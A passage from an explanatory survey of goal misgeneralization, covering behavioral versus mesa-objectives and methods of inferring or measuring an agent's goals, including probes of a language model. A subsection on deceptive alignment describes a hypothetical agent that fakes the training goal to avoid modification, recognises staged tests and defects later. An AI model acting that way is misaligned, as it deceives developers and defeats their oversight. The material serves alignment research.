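$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$. Each term is the probability that an agent with that reward would produce the trajectory, multiplied by a prior probability $\eta(R)$. The right-hand sum does the same for fixed policies $d$. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate behavioral objective, proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

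Orseau and colleagues used a gridworld with four possible goals and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The devices can fit almost any behavior, but prior probability is spread over so many of them that each gets little. A goal that predicts the trajectory well therefore easily becomes the more probable explanation.

The test addresses the 2021 dilemma by making its assumptions explicit. In the gridworld version, an agent is assumed to take a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. An agent can therefore have a goal and still make mistakes, which are defined relative to the assumed goal. The only candidate goals are squares to reach, which excludes degenerate rewards.

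Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the trajectories with rules they wrote, not with trained agents. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions.

| What the policy does | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
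| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new starting point, unless it comes across the path it memorized (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorted all of them correctly, but these were easy cases because the goal-directed policies always took a shortest path and the list of possible goals included the right one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. For CoinRun and the other Procgen games, they relied on hypotheses about the goal and follow-up experiments like the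 permeable wall.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the definition "semi-formal" because it never specifies what counts as low reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a requirement that it lacks: the model must be *capable* of the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief retraining, can make it do the task well. This definition is a practical way to separate inability from a different goal, though they call it provisional. The requirement matters for the CoinRun agent because one could say that it never learned how to pursue a coin, although a wrong goal is the more natural reading.

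Shah and colleagues also drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

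A behavioral objective can also match the intended goal only in part. In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it continued to favor shields after the monsters were gone, but less than an agent that always preferred them would have. Its behavioral objective lay between the intended goal and the simplest wrong one.

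### How rare can the revealing levels be?

All these cases, like the red-door maze, involve what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls "goal-environment ambiguity". The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a few revealing levels can remove the ambiguity. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels are needed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

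They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can score perfectly on the wrong goal (the "proxy") while scoring badly on the true one. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with this policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, training could produce a mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese if only 1% of levels had cheese away from the corner.

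Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward in that level. For example, the adversary should move the cheese if the agent ignores it. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ also has average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ over any mix of the same levels, including the mix it meets after training. The adversary has much the same role as Amin and Singh's experimenter, but here the purpose is to change the agent's goal, and nobody has to know the proxy in advance.

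Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, needed about 10% to avoid goal misgeneralization in mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner and in a version of keys and chests. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% threshold from CoinRun therefore does not apply generally.

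Training against an adversary usually did better. With the cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels. The best method generalized well in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, but it used a solver written specially to calculate the highest possible reward in each level. When the same adversary had to estimate this from the highest reward seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, where agents seldom get a high reward in distinguishing levels by luck. The approach also assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels and that the base objective scores them correctly.

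### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system on several objectives in turn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this affects the system's goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on one object only and 96 trained on a second object afterward. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and some pairs included colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

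Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

$$\sigma(s_A - s_B), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is a small case of inferring a reward from behavior under an assumed model of choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Most of the agents' behavior toward unfamiliar pairs therefore fits a ranking. This is good evidence that a behavioral objective can summarize more than the choices used to infer it.

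The ranking also depended on earlier base objectives. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second, even if the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the second object's new feature less.

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their model simulates how training changes ten numbers that determine how much an agent values each color and shape. They fitted its 57 settings to a larger set of 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects present. The model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training even when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation.

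They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, and their results on color and shape are a reason not to generalize too quickly. Their agents relied more on shape than on color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. The results differed even though both teams trained convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, with the same algorithm.

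## Should goals be read from behavior or from internal structure?

Some critics think the behavioral objective makes the concept of a mesa-objective unnecessary. Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, argued this in a 2019 comment on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' work. He accepted that a trained system could pursue something other than the base objective, but he doubted that it mattered whether the system represented that goal internally or only acted as if it had the goal.

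### Trees, game players and faulty maps

Everitt relied on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In Dennett's view, the ascription is justified by how well it predicts the system's behavior. A tree, for example, behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight its leaves catch. Everitt thinks it is right to treat the tree as an agent, even though it has no mental picture of the sun and any "computation" happened in the evolution that produced it.

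His other example was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how many points each possible move in a video game will lead to. The program makes the move with the highest estimate. It acts as if it wanted a high score, though it never searches through future moves.

Everitt questioned whether a mesa-objective is a better guide than a behavioral objective after a distributional shift. The DQN will keep pursuing a high score wherever its estimates stay accurate. But an agent that really does search may rely on a learned model of its environment, and that model may make no sense in unfamiliar surroundings. In that case, knowing what the agent is trying to maximize does little to help us predict what it will do.

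Vlad Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, defended the distinction, though he said he was not convinced he was correct. He argued that any description of a system as an agent breaks down somewhere. "It looks as if it optimizes X" doesn't help us predict where, because it doesn't specify what causes the behavior. If we know that the system evaluates X internally and acts on the result, we can look for situations where that evaluation goes wrong or becomes disconnected from the rest of the system. This knowledge would lead us to expect failures like that of the searching agent with the bad model.

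Suppose an agent in the red-door maze plans routes to red objects, and its learned map treats every gap in a wall as passable. In a new maze, some gaps contain glass, and the agent walks up to a pane and gets stuck. We could not predict this from the mesa-objective "reach something red" alone, so Everitt is right about the mesa-objective taken by itself. If we also knew about the faulty map, we could predict the failure, including which pane the agent will walk into, so Mikulik is right about the mechanism as a whole.

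The tree is a harder case for Mikulik's argument. If we say that it seeks sunlight, we can predict that it will grow toward a gap in the canopy. To predict its response to an unusual lamp, we would want to know which features of light affect its growth, but a botanist can find that out without supposing that the tree searches for anything. Mikulik's argument is therefore a good reason to study mechanisms but a weaker reason to expect a mesa-objective among them.

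Later that year, Matthew Barnett made a related point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* The definition seems to exclude people, because most human optimization is implicit, yet people are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. Barnett also worried that researchers who expect an explicit objective inside a network may look for something that isn't there.

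Mikulik replied that he would happily drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. His main point was that an agent's own goals generally differ from its reward. He still thought goals were more than a stance an observer takes, because neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain.

Everitt did not object to the concept of a behavioral objective. When a reader used it to criticize a claim in one of his papers, that trained agents appear to optimize their training reward, Everitt agreed that the claim was too strong.

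### Deception

Deceptive alignment, in which an agent acts as if it shares the training goal in order to protect a different one, seems to require the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective. For example, the agent's mesa-objective might be to make paperclips, while its behavioral objective seems to be doing its assigned tasks.

One reader of the 2019 exchange used this to defend the distinction. Another replied that a behavioral objective of making paperclips is consistent with playing along for a while and then defecting, and the first reader agreed.

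The two readers were considering different ranges of behavior. In training, the agent's behavior fits "do the tasks", and it also fits "make paperclips" if we assume the agent is trying to avoid modification. But its whole policy includes what it would do once it was safe from modification, and "do the tasks" does not fit that. So if perfect IRL works from the whole policy, the hidden goal is the behavioral objective, as with the red-seeking agent in the maze.

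This preserves the definition but doesn't help the developers much. They need to know the agent's goal before it has a real opportunity to defect, and a staged opportunity can reveal that goal only if the agent believes it is real. Amin and Singh's experimenter can put an agent in any environment, but their theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward there. An agent that recognizes the experiment and behaves well to protect its goal sees itself in a different environment from the one the experimenter intended.

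### Defining intent by the mesa-objective

Hubinger's 2020 definitions define intent alignment in terms of the behavioral objective. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski objected that this makes "intent" a fact about what the system accomplishes, which leaves little reason to separate it from impact. He proposed calling a system intent aligned if the optimal policy for its *mesa-objective* would be good for humans. Outer and inner alignment would then directly imply intent alignment. "Inner robustness", meaning good performance on the mesa-objective after a distributional shift, would replace capability robustness.

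The proposal is tidier, but it covers only systems that have a mesa-objective. One commenter agreed that intent should not be purely behavioral, but pointed out that if intentional action requires a mesa-objective, people may not act intentionally either. They wanted a notion of intent that also covers messy, partly competing internal heuristics. Rohin Shah doubted that real systems would have mesa-objectives in the usual sense, and was content to talk about whatever a system is "trying to do". Demski replied to the first commenter that behavioral objectives also assume that some function summarizes the policy. He thought the only difference was whether the system "thinks explicitly in those terms".

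Another commenter tried to separate the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective by how many environments the observer has seen. The mesa-objective would be whatever goal fits the agent's actions in every environment that physics allows, and the behavioral objective would be whatever goal fits its actions in the environments actually tested. Suppose an agent's test results fit goals X, Y and Z, and it then does badly at X in a new environment. It may lack the ability, or it may never have pursued X. On these definitions, capability robustness is hard to measure because the behavioral objective can change with the next test.

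The commenter later decided that these definitions were "exactly backwards". Perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seems to require behavior from the full range of environments, so the behavioral objective should be the one that fits the system's behavior in all of them. A mesa-objective may fit its behavior in only some environments, because an optimizer can act against its own goal. For example, a person may want to maximize their happiness but often do things that don't.

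Under the reversed version, the only reward that fits an agent's behavior across all possible environments may be a constant one. This could mean that the agent never pursues anything coherently, or that it coherently pursues different goals in different ranges of environments. The commenter concluded that any mention of a mesa-objective should specify the range of environments it applies to.

That is good advice for behavioral objectives too, but neither version preserves the original contrast. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective by what the system uses in its computations, while the commenter defines both notions by what the agent does. Under the commenter's definition, even a table of stored answers could have a "mesa-objective".

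### Is goal-directedness a property of behavior?

A parallel dispute concerns *goal-directedness*, or how far a system pursues any goal. Adam Shimi argued that it depends only on a system's complete behavior, across all environments. He reasoned that people care about goal-directedness because it bears on whether AI systems are safe and competitive, which depends on how they behave. On this view, two systems that always act alike are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. Shimi left internal structure out of the definition, though he allowed that studying it may be the only practical way to find out how a system will behave.

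Critics attacked the argument from several sides:

- Anger is an internal state that helps predict whether someone is dangerous. Two equally angry people can still differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one of them is tired. A predictor of behavior need not be defined by behavior.
- Goals cause behavior, so it is a mistake to infer that they consist of it.
- Finite, generally intelligent systems that behaved identically everywhere would probably think in much the same way. The lookup table is too remote from anything we could meet to guide our concepts.
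- AlphaGo with its search and AlphaGo's network alone may be hard to tell apart from their play. Knowing which one is playing still helps to predict its moves in new positions.

Shimi conceded that his main argument probably failed, but he kept the view that identical behavior means identical goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he denied being a behaviorist, noting that Dennett also ascribes beliefs and desires, but only on the evidence of behavior and circumstances. He added that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce certain kinds of behavior, so we need to understand that range of behavior anyway. A reader asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could imitate almost any behavior for a time. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure anyone could detect the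 deception.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* develops the opposite approach. It came out of research mentored by Hubinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. It starts from an analogy with two kinds of simple abstract machine. A deterministic machine has exactly one next state for each input, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Any nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent, usually far larger, so one cannot tell which kind a machine is from its input and output alone. One can call a machine nondeterministic "behaviorally" if that gives the simpler description of what it does, and "mechanistically" if its internal transitions are nondeterministic.

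An agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal. The central conjecture is that behaviorally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed, at least if their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. If so, reading goals from behavior and reading them from internal structure would mostly give the same answer for the most capable systems. How much optimization training can store in heuristics is still an open question, but Hubinger's picture of OpenAI Five suggests it may be quite a lot.

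### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher the better a goal predicts a system's choices, compared with random guessing. For a single choice among $n$ actions,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}$$

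Here $U$ is the utility function that expresses the goal, and $\pi$ is the policy under study. The comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. A higher $\beta$ means a stronger tendency to choose actions with high utility, so maximizing over $\beta$ finds the level of competence that best matches the system.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse scores 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

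| What the mouse does | Best-fitting $\beta$ | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | $\infty$ | 0.69 |
| Moves toward it 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Moves *away* from it 80% of the time | −0.69 | 0.19 |

The last row arises because $\beta$ can be negative, so a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would distinguish the two.

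When the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score across a class of utility functions. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the true reward did. The behavioral objective therefore differed from the base objective, even though the policy was optimal for the latter.

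The score depends on which variables the observer includes. If the "goal" may refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the bottle cap. If the observer leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Distributional shift is also a problem, because two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that studying mechanisms might overcome both problems, but they considered behavioral methods more tractable.

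Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behavior or internal structure. In one objection to behavioral measures, they imagine a grid without cheese, where a mouse that seeks cheese looks just like one that wanders. MEG is 0 for every mouse there, which seems reasonable if it measures the evidence for a goal. Their problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and there are always finer distinctions to draw. They also point out that with a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

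One argument against mechanistic measures is that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse looking for cheese represents only "something yellow". In some research, mice have also learned to track their progress through a task without needing to represent its goal explicitly.

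Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals, but the failure of two kinds of classifier is weak evidence for this. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information, and running each network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal it.

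Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a measurement describes how well a system fits a modeling framework. This agrees with the IRL results, where an inferred reward depends on the assumed model of choice. Observers who adopt the same framework should still get the same answer, so the measurements aren't arbitrary, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that they can be useful.

### Looking inside a language model

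*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines the two approaches. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of grids and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side, with six different wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they generated 10 grids, ran the model 10 times on each, and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

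Accuracy fell as grids became larger and more crowded. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a fixed rule like "go right". In the grids with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

Behavior alone cannot show whether a bad move came from a different goal or a mistaken belief about the grid. To find out, the researchers trained *probes*, small networks that predict some fact from another model's internal activations, in this case what was in each square. The probes were correct about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, though they recovered walls less well. The researchers then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid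 decoded by the probes.

| Wall density | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded grid | Share of wrong moves that the decoded grid explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded grid explained 57.9% of the wrong moves, averaged over grid sizes. This kind of evidence is needed in the cleaning robot case, because it bears on the agent's beliefs separately from its goal. The percentages probably overstate somewhat how much the decoded grid explains. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so even an inaccurate decoded grid would account for some errors by chance.

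Other probes tested for plans in the model's activations. They predicted its next move 66% of the time after it had reasoned about a grid, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for random guessing. They predicted all of the next five moves at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can extract a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that fact. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where they had moved the goal or the agent. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid text or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map had no effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*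 also proposes using interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from those that only appear to.

The probes also found beliefs and plans, not a mesa-objective. The prompt told the model which square to reach, so the activations could encode that square's location as part of the model's representation of the grid, even if the model doesn't rank moves by it. The model's tendency to move toward the useless keys is closer to a goal that nobody specified, and the evidence for it came from behavior.
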